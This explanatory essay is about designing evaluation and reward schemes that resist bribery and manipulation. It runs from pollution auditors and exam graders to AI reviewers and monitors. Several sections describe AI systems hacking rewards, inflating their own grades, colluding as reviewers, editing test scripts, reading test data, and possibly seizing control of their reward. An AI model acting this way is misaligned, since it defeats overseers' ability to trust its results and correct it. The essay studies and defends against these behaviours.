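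Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random for the new system, which had four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although the researchers estimated the cost of a proper audit at about 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample.
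- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The first two parts helped meet the collusion-proof condition by removing the plant's easiest bribe, the promise of future business. The last two helped by making honesty more valuable to the auditor.

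Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with independent measurements in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| How much more often audits than back-checks put a reading within the legal limit | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
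| Audits putting airborne particles at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks finding them in that range | 19% | 14% |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. As the third row shows, auditors who lied under the old system tended to report a figure just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings were also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues argue that honest reports gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator would act on them.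 The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1 percent of readings are capped, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings are genuine.

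The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Accuracy pay started a year later, which provides some weaker evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, compared with the trend at other plants. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the jump suggests that the payments helped. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. It also didn't come just from giving firms more money, because they could have spent that money on better audits under either system.

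Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, auditors could keep the higher pay or share it with the plants. They also warn that the effects might shrink over time if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The back-checkers are also evaluators, so the collusion-proof condition applies to them.

### Teachers who graded their own schools' pupils

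Evaluators may give false praise even if nobody offers them anything. High-school pupils in New York State usually need to score at least 65 on the Regents exams to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at the pupils' own schools graded the exams. Pupils were 5 times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016). Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts for converting marks into final scores.

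Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied ten years of exam results from New York City. They estimate that from 2004 to 2010 teachers raised over 40 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cutoff. One opportunity came from a rule, meant to improve accuracy, that required schools to regrade maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. Teachers therefore knew which pupils had narrowly failed.

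In 2011, the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short, and manipulation dropped by about 80 percent, even though teachers still graded pupils from their own schools. In 2012, teachers from other schools took over the grading at central locations, and manipulation disappeared. Because the second reform was added to the first, the figures don't show what outside grading would have achieved alone. They also compare different years and don't come from a randomised experiment, but it is hard to think of another reason why the excess of scores at the cutoffs would vanish.

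Pressure on schools to meet targets doesn't seem to explain the manipulation, since Dee and colleagues found that neither school accountability systems nor performance pay accounted for it. They conclude that many teachers wanted to help pupils avoid the consequences of failing.

The collusion-proof condition can include this motive. Suppose the evaluator values each point the agent gains as if it were k points of its own. If the agent pays a bribe of b for false praise worth 6, the evaluator gains

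tb + k(6 − b)

If t is greater than k, the evaluator gains the most when the agent pays the full 6, for a gain of 6t. Otherwise, the evaluator gains the most when the agent pays nothing, for a gain of 6k. Honesty must therefore be worth at least 6 times the larger of t and k. Even if bribery were impossible, the designer would still have to deal with sympathetic evaluators, either by making them lose more when they are dishonest or by choosing evaluators who don't know the agent.

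Raising a pupil's score above the cutoff, as the teachers did, made the pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the courses required for an advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues suggest that some pupils who passed this way never learned the basics they needed for harder courses.

### Scoring AI reviewers against one another

Back-checks need someone who can measure the truth. This is often difficult with AI agents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that agents hold information their supervisor can't see, including the contents of their context windows and much of their reasoning. If several agents have related information, the designer can use each one's report to check the others.

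*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows how such peer scoring could work. Its example can be recast with two AI reviewers who check programs. Half the programs are sound, and neither reviewer finds a flaw in them. The other half are flawed, and exactly one reviewer finds the flaw, with each equally likely to do so. The designer wants to approve only the sound programs, but each reviewer gains a point from approving any program.

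A reviewer who finds a flaw can be certain that the other found none. A reviewer who finds no flaw should put the chance that the other found none at 2/3. The designer knows this, so it can treat each report as a forecast of the other reviewer's report and score it with a proper scoring rule:

2 × (probability given to the other's report) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

| | Other reports no flaw | Other reports a flaw |
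|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports no flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Reviewer reports a flaw | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer who found no flaw has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 7/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 5/9 for saying so, and 1/3 for inventing one. A reviewer who found a flaw expects 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Either lie lowers the expected payoff by 2/9. The designer also subtracts the point that a reviewer gains from approving, and sets an unlimited penalty for approving or rejecting a program against the rule. Honesty is then each reviewer's best choice as long as the other is honest, even though the designer never learns directly whether a program is sound.

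Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any number of agents from two upwards and any rule that the agents are able to carry out, but only under demanding conditions:

- **Different private information must lead to different beliefs about the other agents.** If each reviewer's chance of finding a flaw had nothing to do with what the other found, their beliefs about each other would always be the same, and the scores couldn't separate honest reports from lies.
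- **The designer must know which beliefs go with which information.** In the example, it has to know the 2/3.
- **The rewards must be as large as necessary.** If lying could gain a reviewer up to 6 points in some other way, the designer would have to multiply the scores by at least 6 ÷ 2/9 = 27. If the two beliefs were 0.67 and 0.66 instead of 2/3 and 1, it would have to multiply them by 30,000. This may be less of a problem with AI agents than with people, since their rewards need not cost money.

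In practice, designers rarely know agents' beliefs about one another. Bergemann and colleagues point to experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who had an expert model estimate how likely one agent's answer was, given another's. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy a model had lost when the experimenters trained it to deceive.

The guarantee covers only one agent changing its behaviour at a time. Suppose the two reviewers agree to always report that they found no flaw. Each then scores 7/9 on every program, compared with an average of 2/3 if both are honest, and the designer approves every flawed program. Either reviewer could score 1 by breaking the agreement and reporting a flaw, so the pair needs some way to enforce it, and repeated dealings might be enough. Copies of the same model might also arrive at the same lie without communicating.

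### Opposite biases and biased monitors

The designer can also make agents compete. Bergemann and colleagues consider two agents who both know the right answer but are biased in opposite directions, by amounts the designer doesn't know. Suppose a job deserves a 5, but one evaluator would like to give it a 7 and the other a 3. Each loses the square of the distance between the score it gives and the score it would like to give. If the designer knows only that the biases are equal and opposite, it can use a version of their scheme that penalises both evaluators for disagreeing:

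4.5 × (difference between the two scores)²

The evaluators' best responses to each other are then 5.2 and 4.8. A larger penalty would bring both scores closer to 5.

The scheme can be adapted to biases of unequal size, but the designer must know how one bias depends on the other. If both evaluators were inclined to give a 7, they would agree on 7 and incur no penalty. If one were inclined to give a 7 and the other an honest 5, they would give 6.1 and 5.9. So agreement between evaluators is poor evidence of accuracy if they may share a bias, as two models trained on similar data could.

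Their last example returns to how much discretion a biased evaluator should have. A weak AI monitor can see a stronger agent's bias but not the right answer, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the monitor would like every answer to be 0.1 too high, and the agent has a bias of either 0 or 0.3. The designer's loss is the squared error. If the monitor may only approve or block the agent, it will approve in both cases, for a loss of 0 if the agent is unbiased and 0.09 if it is biased. If the monitor may set the agent's rewards, it will steer the agent to the answer the monitor prefers, for a loss of 0.01 in both cases. Between these two options, the designer should let the monitor set the rewards only if the chance that the agent is biased is more than one in nine.

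The designer can do better by giving the monitor a fixed menu of reward schemes, one for each bias the agent might have. The scheme that matches the agent's bias cancels it exactly. Any other scheme sometimes tempts the agent to give an extreme answer that the monitor dislikes too, so even a biased monitor does best by choosing the matching one. The designer needs to know only the largest bias the monitor could have.

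With this protection, a small honest mistake by the monitor can lead to a very wrong answer. If the monitor misjudged the agent's bias by 0.05 and chose the scheme to match that estimate, the agent would give an extreme answer 5 percent of the time. If the monitor's own bias could be as large as 0.1, that answer would have to be above 1.55 or below −0.55, although the right answer always lies between 0 and 1. The proof also leaves out side payments, so it doesn't cover an agent that bribes the monitor to choose a different scheme.

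## When correlation alone brings the incentive back

If every causal path from lobbying to reward is cut, the agent can't increase its reward by lobbying. It may still lobby because it treats lobbying as evidence of a high score, because it has learned to pursue scores that merely accompanied good work, or because training happened to keep agents that lobby.

### A score sealed before the agent acts

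Suppose a reviewer enjoys attention. Before each job, the reviewer studies the agent's past work, predicts whether it will lobby, and seals a score in an envelope. The score is 10 if the reviewer expects lobbying and 4 otherwise. The probability that the sealed score is 10 is 0.9 if the agent lobbies and 0.3 if it works carefully. The agent's reward is the sealed score.

No arrow runs from the agent's action to the envelope, so the graphical test shows no incentive to lobby. The agent's choice still depends on how it calculates expected reward. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given the action, as if the agent had just learned that it would take that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action would cause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

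An evidential agent calculates:

- lobbying: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4
- careful work: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

so it lobbies. A causal agent starts from the probability q that the envelope already holds a 10. It expects 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q whatever it does, so it is indifferent. Any small bonus for quality would lead it to work carefully, while the evidential agent would need a bonus of more than 9.4 − 5.8 = 3.6 points. If the reviewer predicted less well, so that the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, a bonus of just over 0.6 would be enough.

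The case is a variant of Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick introduced the problem to philosophy in 1969, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still uses it to study learning agents. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, an evidential agent expects $900,000 from taking only the opaque box and $101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. A causal agent takes both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

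Such evaluators are more plausible when the agent is software than when it is a person. Anyone with a copy of a software agent can run it to see what it will do, and Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that successful software normally exists in many copies.

### When an overseer estimates the value of an action

Oesterheld studied agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who estimates how much good each action does. Two calculations are then at work, the overseer's estimate and the agent's prediction of its reward, and either can be causal or evidential. If they differ, what the overseer looks at determines which one governs the agent's behaviour:

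| What the overseer judges by | Causal agent, evidential overseer | Evidential agent, causal overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Behaves causally | Behaves evidentially |
| The action alone | Behaves evidentially | Behaves causally |

Suppose an overseer rewards the agent with the overseer's own estimate of the sealed score. If the overseer opens the envelope first, the reward is the number inside, and each agent behaves as before. If the overseer leaves the envelope closed and uses the evidential formula, the reward is 9.4 for lobbying and 5.8 for care. Even a causal agent then lobbies, because lobbying causes the overseer to give the higher reward. If the overseer uses the causal formula instead, the reward is the same for both actions, so even an evidential agent has no reason to lobby.

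A designer could easily build an evidential overseer by accident. Once the agent has acted, the evidential formula gives the more accurate estimate of what is in the envelope, and Oesterheld notes that causal decision theorists agree. A reward model fitted to past scores would therefore learn to predict 9.4 and 5.8 and reward lobbying.

To leave such judgements to the overseer, the designer must ensure that the overseer assigns the reward before observing the result. MONA also requires the overseer to give approval before observing the result, but for a different reason. Assigning the reward this early makes it less accurate, which may slow learning. Oesterheld's proofs cover single decisions by an agent that has already formed a model of the world.

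### Self-knowledge and the choice of a policy

An agent that knows itself well may learn nothing about its score from its own action. Suppose the reviewer's prediction depends only on whether an agent is eager to please, and eager agents get a 10 while all others get a 4. Of the agents that lobby, 90 percent are eager, compared with 30 percent of those that work carefully. Lobbying is therefore evidence of a higher score for an agent that doesn't know whether it is eager. But if the agent already knows it is eager, it expects a 10 whatever it does. Knowing the trait screens off the correlation, meaning that the action gives the agent no further information about its score.

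Oesterheld disagrees with the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued in 1981 that evidential and causal agents always behave alike. Screening off requires the agent to know everything relevant that the reviewer knew. If the reviewer ran a copy of the agent on the same job, the best evidence about the score is what the copy decided, and the agent can't know that until it has made its own decision.

Another reply is to treat the agent's whole policy as the decision. The reviewer's prediction depends on the policy, so the diagram gains a path:

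policy → reviewer's prediction → sealed score → reward

Lobbying is now the better choice under both theories, because always lobbying earns 9.4 on average and always working carefully earns 5.8. Drawing the diagram this way helps the designer because the graphical test now gives a warning.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes something similar for single actions. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would lead to the best result. This agent would lobby if the reviewer predicted its behavior by working through the same function, but not if lobbying and high scores merely had a common cause. The standard example of a common cause is an imaginary lesion that produces both cancer and a taste for smoking, so giving up smoking would not prevent the cancer.

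The designer can avoid the dispute by hiding the agent's identity and history from the reviewer, so that the sealed score can't depend on a prediction of what this particular agent will do.

### What learning agents converge to

Most agents learn by trial and error and have no explicit decision theory. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied learners that estimate the value of each action in environments that respond directly to the agent's policy. In their example, careful driving may work best for a self-driving car if other drivers don't know how it will behave on a given day. Once they know that this type of car is always careful, they cut it off more often.

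In the envelope example, let p be the share of jobs on which the agent lobbies, and suppose the reviewer's chance of sealing a 10 is 0.3 + 0.6p. The average sealed score is then 5.8 + 3.6p, whichever action the agent takes on a given job. If lobbying reduces the agent's reward by one point, careful work earns one point more than lobbying at every value of p. A learner that compares the two actions therefore shifts towards careful work and ends up averaging 5.8, although it would average 8.4 if it always lobbied.

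Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this. If such a learner keeps exploring, learns accurate values and increasingly takes the actions it values most, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one under which every action the agent takes is the best available given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns an average of 10p when it takes one box and 5 + 10p when it takes both. It can settle only on taking both, for a reward of 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

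This helps the designer because a common family of learning methods ignores the correlation that gives an evidential agent a reason to lobby. But Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners that assign values to whole policies converge on the policy with the highest evidential value, which here is constant lobbying.

Some learners also never settle on a policy. Suppose a reviewer inspects whichever half of a report it expects the agent to neglect. The only ratifiable policy is to neglect each half equally often. An agent that nearly always takes the action it currently values most can't maintain that mixture, so its policy keeps changing.

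The evidence is thinner for language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning shifted the model Kimi towards causal decision theory in games where an agent chooses whether to cooperate with a copy of itself. This shift fits Bell and colleagues' theory, but according to the post, measurements in more realistic settings are still needed.

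### When the data fit two goals

An agent with a sound decision theory can still pursue the score instead of quality if the two always matched in training. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. An agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 that reward follows quality and not the score will therefore still have odds of 9 to 1 after a million jobs in which the two matched.

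Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would resolve the ambiguity by experiment. In the original lobbying example, careful work is worth 8 under either hypothesis, while rushing and lobbying is worth 5 if reward follows quality and 11 if it follows the score. At odds of 9 to 1, trying it once has an expected reward of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 11 = 5.6, which is 2.4 less than care. But with probability 0.1 the agent discovers that it can earn 3 extra points on every later job. The trial is worthwhile if

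0.1 × 3 × (number of later jobs) > 2.4

that is, if more than eight jobs remain. At odds of 99 to 1, it needs more than 98.

Their argument that such an agent would go on to take control of its reward rests on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses, so that it thinks of both, and must plan rationally, so that it sees the value of a test. It must not start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, and the test must require little sacrifice. Some action available to it must let it control the reward, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, concludes that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

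One common reply is that a trained system may not try to get reward. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* lists this reply among its topics. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, so it may produce a collection of habits, or a system that aims to do good work, and neither has to form hypotheses about where reward comes from. This is a serious objection to applying the argument to today's models, but it is weaker for systems designed to plan towards a goal inferred from feedback.

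The assumption about bias is also open to doubt, because a language model has a rich idea of helpful work before anyone rewards it. The calculation above shows that a stronger bias makes the experiment less attractive, but that an agent with enough jobs ahead of it will still try it. A myopic agent has no use for what it would learn from the experiment, so at odds of 9 to 1 it works carefully. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia as a possible remedy, along with imitation learning and risk aversion, but have concerns about all three.

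The designer can also supply data that separate the two hypotheses. If some training jobs include lobbying, and the designer sets the reward for them to the uninfluenced score of 5, the agent learns that reward doesn't follow the reported score. It still can't tell whether reward follows quality or the output of the program that computes the reward, though it may find that program harder to influence than the reviewer.

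### Measuring how far a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested which goal language models had learned. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. In one example, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even numbers.

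Models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. Changing a single belief would not have been enough to show that a model was trying to please graders. A model that learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, might write more of them because it assumes that users like them too, or just because the documents brought them to mind.

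The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. For the first copy, the grader prefers comprehensions, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions in copy 1) − (share of comprehensions in copy 2)

If the copies used comprehensions 80 and 30 percent of the time, the gap would be 50 points. The gap would be negative if the model followed the other authority. If reading about comprehensions merely reminded the model of them, the gap would be near zero, because both copies read about them.

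The team applied this to successive checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps stayed close to zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had become more responsive to the grader and not to authority in general.

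The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did. A good result on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expected the grader to reward honesty.

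Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit faulty rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Similar training changed the gap much less in Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's own impression of how strongly each model had learned to exploit rewards.

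The researchers set the beliefs themselves, so the gap measures the effect of those beliefs. It doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The o3 trend comes from a single training run without the safety training that a released model would get. In the LessWrong discussion of the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader asked whether the method works only because developers don't yet use it in training. If they did, models might learn to distrust such documents as well.

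### Selection can reward what the objective ignores

An agent can also come to lobby without pursuing scores at all. In the two-job example, lobbying on the first job raises only the second score. An agent rewarded for each job separately should work carefully on both, for a total of 16, because lobbying lowers the first score from 8 to 5. But the designer might train many such agents and keep those with the highest totals. An agent that lobbied on the first job by chance would total 5 + 14 = 19, so the designer would keep it and discard the careful ones.

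Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this a hidden incentive in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They found that learners with a purely short-term objective could still learn to change their environment for later benefit when an outer process copied the most successful learners. The designer's diagram of a single agent's reward leaves this path out:

action → reviewer's mood → later scores → which agents the designer keeps

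Developers select in this way whenever they compare checkpoints, training settings or rival versions of a product by their total scores.

Their remedy is to move the learners between environments during training. Suppose a lobbying agent and a careful agent exchange reviewers after the first job. The lobbying agent then scores 5 + 8 = 13, while the careful agent gets the reviewer the lobbying agent won over and scores 8 + 14 = 22, so selection favours the careful agent. If the designer instead compared whole teams of agents, two lobbying agents would total 38 and two careful ones 32, whether or not teammates exchanged reviewers. Selecting by uninfluenced scores avoids the problem for both individual agents and teams, provided the designer can calculate those scores.

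Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what motives selection might produce in more capable systems. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode. A return-seeker wants only its present action to be reinforced. An influence-seeker wants to be the system that the developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward. All three would do well in training, so developers can't tell them apart by their training results. MONA favours return-seekers over reward-seekers, and return-seekers may be safer because a single action gives less room for a harmful plan.

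These types are idealised, but they suggest a danger in training against visible faults. A developer might offer a model real control over its own reward in an isolated test. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept and reveal itself, while an influence-seeker would decline so as not to be removed. Redwood Research warns that repeatedly selecting against models that accept could leave the developer with models whose motives are harder to detect.

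### Giving a model an appetite for scores that is cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes shaping score-seeking instead of eliminating it. The name comes from the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. Before reinforcement learning, the developer teaches the model to want a high score on its current task, up to a maximum of 1. If training then rewards a trick, it should strengthen this limited motive rather than a more dangerous one, such as a desire for power.

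In deployment, the developer truthfully tells the model that it will score 1 whatever it does, unless it behaves dangerously. The score-seeking motive then gives the model no reason to prefer honest work to a trick. This is the flat reward again, which by itself gave the agent no reason to work, so the spillway proposal relies on the model's other motives, such as wanting to help the user.

The proposal works only if those other motives survive training. A desire for scores is enough to produce every behaviour that training rewards, so it might displace the other motives. A satisfied model might also put in less effort. And some tricks may be fixed habits that would continue even if the model were promised a high score.

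The model must also believe the promise. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, developers promise a model enough that it would be indifferent between receiving it for certain and, say, a 99 percent chance of what it wants most. If the model thinks there is an 80 percent chance that they will keep their word, it should cooperate unless its chance of successfully defying them is above 0.99 × 0.8, or about 79 percent. This assumes that all its unwanted motives are easy to satisfy. If a tenth of its motivation were a desire for power, satisfying the other nine tenths would give that desire more control over what it does.

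The spillway also doesn't protect the evaluators during training. The draft instructions allow the model to seek score during training, partly because training is largely isolated from the outside world. Human reviewers aren't isolated in that way, so a designer who trains on their scores would still need a reward that doesn't encourage lobbying.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* reports a first test with the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers put an error into one test for each programming problem, so correct programs failed and the model could earn the reward only by cheating. They compared the spillway with inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that cheating is wanted, so it doesn't learn to cheat when nobody asks. They measured cheating on problems held back from training, and told the spillway model that its score was guaranteed.

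| Method | Cheating after training |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with examples of the intended reasoning | About 10% |
| Spillway, without the examples | About 100% |
| Best general instruction to cheat | About 50% |
| Instruction that names the exact trick | About 0% |

The spillway did better than the general instruction, but it had two stages of preparation that the prompting methods lacked. The examples showed the same kind of trick that training later rewarded, and a developer often won't know in advance what kind that will be. The model had not learned quite the motive that the researchers intended, because it cheated on simple tasks with correct tests when its score wasn't guaranteed, even though honest work would have earned the same score.

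Readers on LessWrong raised a more basic doubt about the 10 percent. The model had learned to cheat under a prompt that described it as unsatisfied, and the final test used a different prompt. It may have cheated less because the habit didn't carry over to the new wording. To check this, one reader suggested using a test prompt that guaranteed the score but differed from the training prompt by only a few words.

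## Test whether a finished scheme still rewards influence

A scheme that in theory doesn't reward influence may still reward some of it in practice. The designer may have underestimated the effect of lobbying, left an arrow out of the diagram, or trained a prediction model on scores the agent had already swayed. The designer can test for this by deliberately influencing the evaluators and measuring how the reward changes.

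The leak share is the fraction of a shift in the evaluator's score that reaches the agent's reward. In the lobbying example, rushed work is worth 5 and lobbying adds 6 points to the reported score. With a leak share of ℓ, rushing and lobbying earns 5 + 6ℓ while careful work earns 8, so lobbying pays if

5 + 6ℓ > 8, or ℓ > 1/2

The leak share is 1 if the agent's reward is the raw score, and 0 if it is the score evaluators would have given without being influenced. If lobbying added 6 points and the designer subtracts 4, the leak share is 1/3, because 2 of the 6 points remain in the reward.

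The threshold depends on how much influence the agent has. Careful work earns 8 in every row of this table:

| Points that lobbying adds to the score | Reward for rushing and lobbying at a leak share of 0.2 | Leak share above which lobbying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 9 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 17 | 0.05 |

A leak share of 0.2 is low enough to deter an agent that can add 6 points by lobbying, but too high to deter one that can add 20. If an agent becomes ten times as persuasive, the designer has to cut the leak share to a tenth to keep the same protection. This works only if the agent has to rush in order to lobby. Otherwise, any leak share above zero would reward lobbying.

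### Running the test

1. Collect a set of finished jobs and keep the work itself fixed.
2. Choose half of them at random and shift the evaluator's score on those by a known amount, through a route the agent could use. The designer might attach a flattering note for the reviewer and record how far the score rises, or add 6 points in the channel that reports it.
3. Run everything that turns scores into rewards. If the scheme includes a model that learns from scores, retrain it on the shifted ones.
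4. Work out how much better off an agent would be for having caused the shift, counting later rewards as well as the present one. Divide that gain by the shift in the score.
5. Repeat the test for other routes and for shifts of other sizes.

When the scheme is decoupled, a designer who looks only at the size of the rewards can get the fourth step wrong. If lobbying raises every score by 6, the leak share is 0 because careful work gains as much as rushed work, but this designer would put it at 1. If a lobbied reviewer adds 6 points to rushed work only, the leak share equals p, the share of jobs on which the agent lobbies. This is why decoupling protected careful work in that case only while p was below 1/2.

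The number of jobs limits how small a leak the designer can detect. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 2. With 100 jobs in each half and a shift of 6 points, the estimated leak has a margin of error of about 0.09. Reducing that to 0.02 would take about 2,100 jobs in each half, or about 190 with a shift of 20. But a filter that discards extreme scores might block a shift of 20 but not a shift of 6, so the designer should test both shifts.

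A flat reward passes this test, so the designer also needs to vary the quality of the work and measure how much of the difference reaches the reward. If only half of it does, careful work leads by 1.5 points instead of 3, and lobbying gets the agent more reward than careful work at any leak share above 1/4. To check that the scheme allows correction, the designer can bring in a stricter reviewer and compare the agent's expected total under that reviewer with what it would get by blocking the change. If it would get more by blocking, the agent has a reason to protect its old reviewer.

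The test covers only the routes the designer tries. *BenchShield* (2026) automates part of the search for routes when the agent works inside software. Before a run, it traces how the things the agent can alter might affect the agent's reward. It found 77 to 100 percent of complete attack paths, compared with 23 to 94 percent for an AI scanner given the same tasks. A second analysis, which uses records from the evaluation's own infrastructure, detected reward hacking during runs with 96 percent accuracy. Tracing software this way wouldn't reveal that a human reviewer is susceptible to flattery.

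### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) compares the two extremes, a leak share of 1 and a leak share of 0, in an experiment on self-grading. ("Wireheading" here means manipulating the measurement that determines one's reward.) Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

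In one condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and this grade was its reward. In another, the model got the same prompt and also graded itself, but its reward came from an external check of the answer. Only the source of the reward differed between these two conditions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of asking for a grade. In a control condition, the model gave no grade.

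Grade inflation here is the average grade minus the average accuracy. When the grade set the reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. When the external check set the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

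Africa and Ting prove that a reward-maximising agent would always inflate under these conditions. Suppose manipulation always earns the maximum reward of 1, honest work earns at most r, and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ. The most the agent can earn from each choice is:

- manipulating at every step: 1/(1 − γ)
- working honestly now and manipulating from then on: r + γ/(1 − γ)

The first is larger by 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. If honest work earns 0.2, each honest step costs the agent 0.8.

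Letting the grade set the reward therefore accounted for about 0.37 of the inflation on summaries (0.92 minus 0.55). The remaining 0.55 isn't a leak, because the grade no longer affected the reward. Nothing in that condition rewarded accurate grades either, so training gave an overconfident model no incentive to become more modest. A designer who saw only the inflated grades would have wrongly concluded that the scheme still rewarded them.

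Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and manipulation as two sources of reward. But accuracy was not rewarded in that condition, so Mistral may have just kept an ability it already had. They also caution that larger models might inflate their grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether people deploy them. The designer would have to include those later benefits when measuring the leak share.

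### Locking the evaluator

When Atinafu and Cohen computed the result from a clean copy of the test script, leaks through the script fell to zero. This locking added 25 to 31 percent to the running time. Most of the increase came from extra runs and checks that active agents triggered, since locking added only about 2 percent when the agent made no edits.

Atinafu and Cohen also wrote an attacker that tried both to change the script and to read the test data during training. In an open workspace, it succeeded at both in every episode. Locking the script stopped only the first attack, and denying access to the test data stopped only the second. Both attacks failed only when the experimenters used both safeguards.

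Reading the test data counts as gaming because it leaves the scoring process unchanged. The leak share doesn't measure gaming, so a scheme with a leak share of zero can still reward an agent for copying answers from the test data.

The experiment didn't train the agents on the scores, so their attempts to change the script show what they already tended to do, not how strongly the setup would have encouraged tampering over time. The attempt rate was one half with each language model, but each figure combines two agent designs, so one design may account for most of the attempts.

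### What reward-hacking benchmarks measure

Benchmarks give agents an opportunity to cheat and count how often they take it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current agents on ten kinds of task. In one, the agent has to work out a photograph's location, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the file counts as cheating only if it tries to read it.

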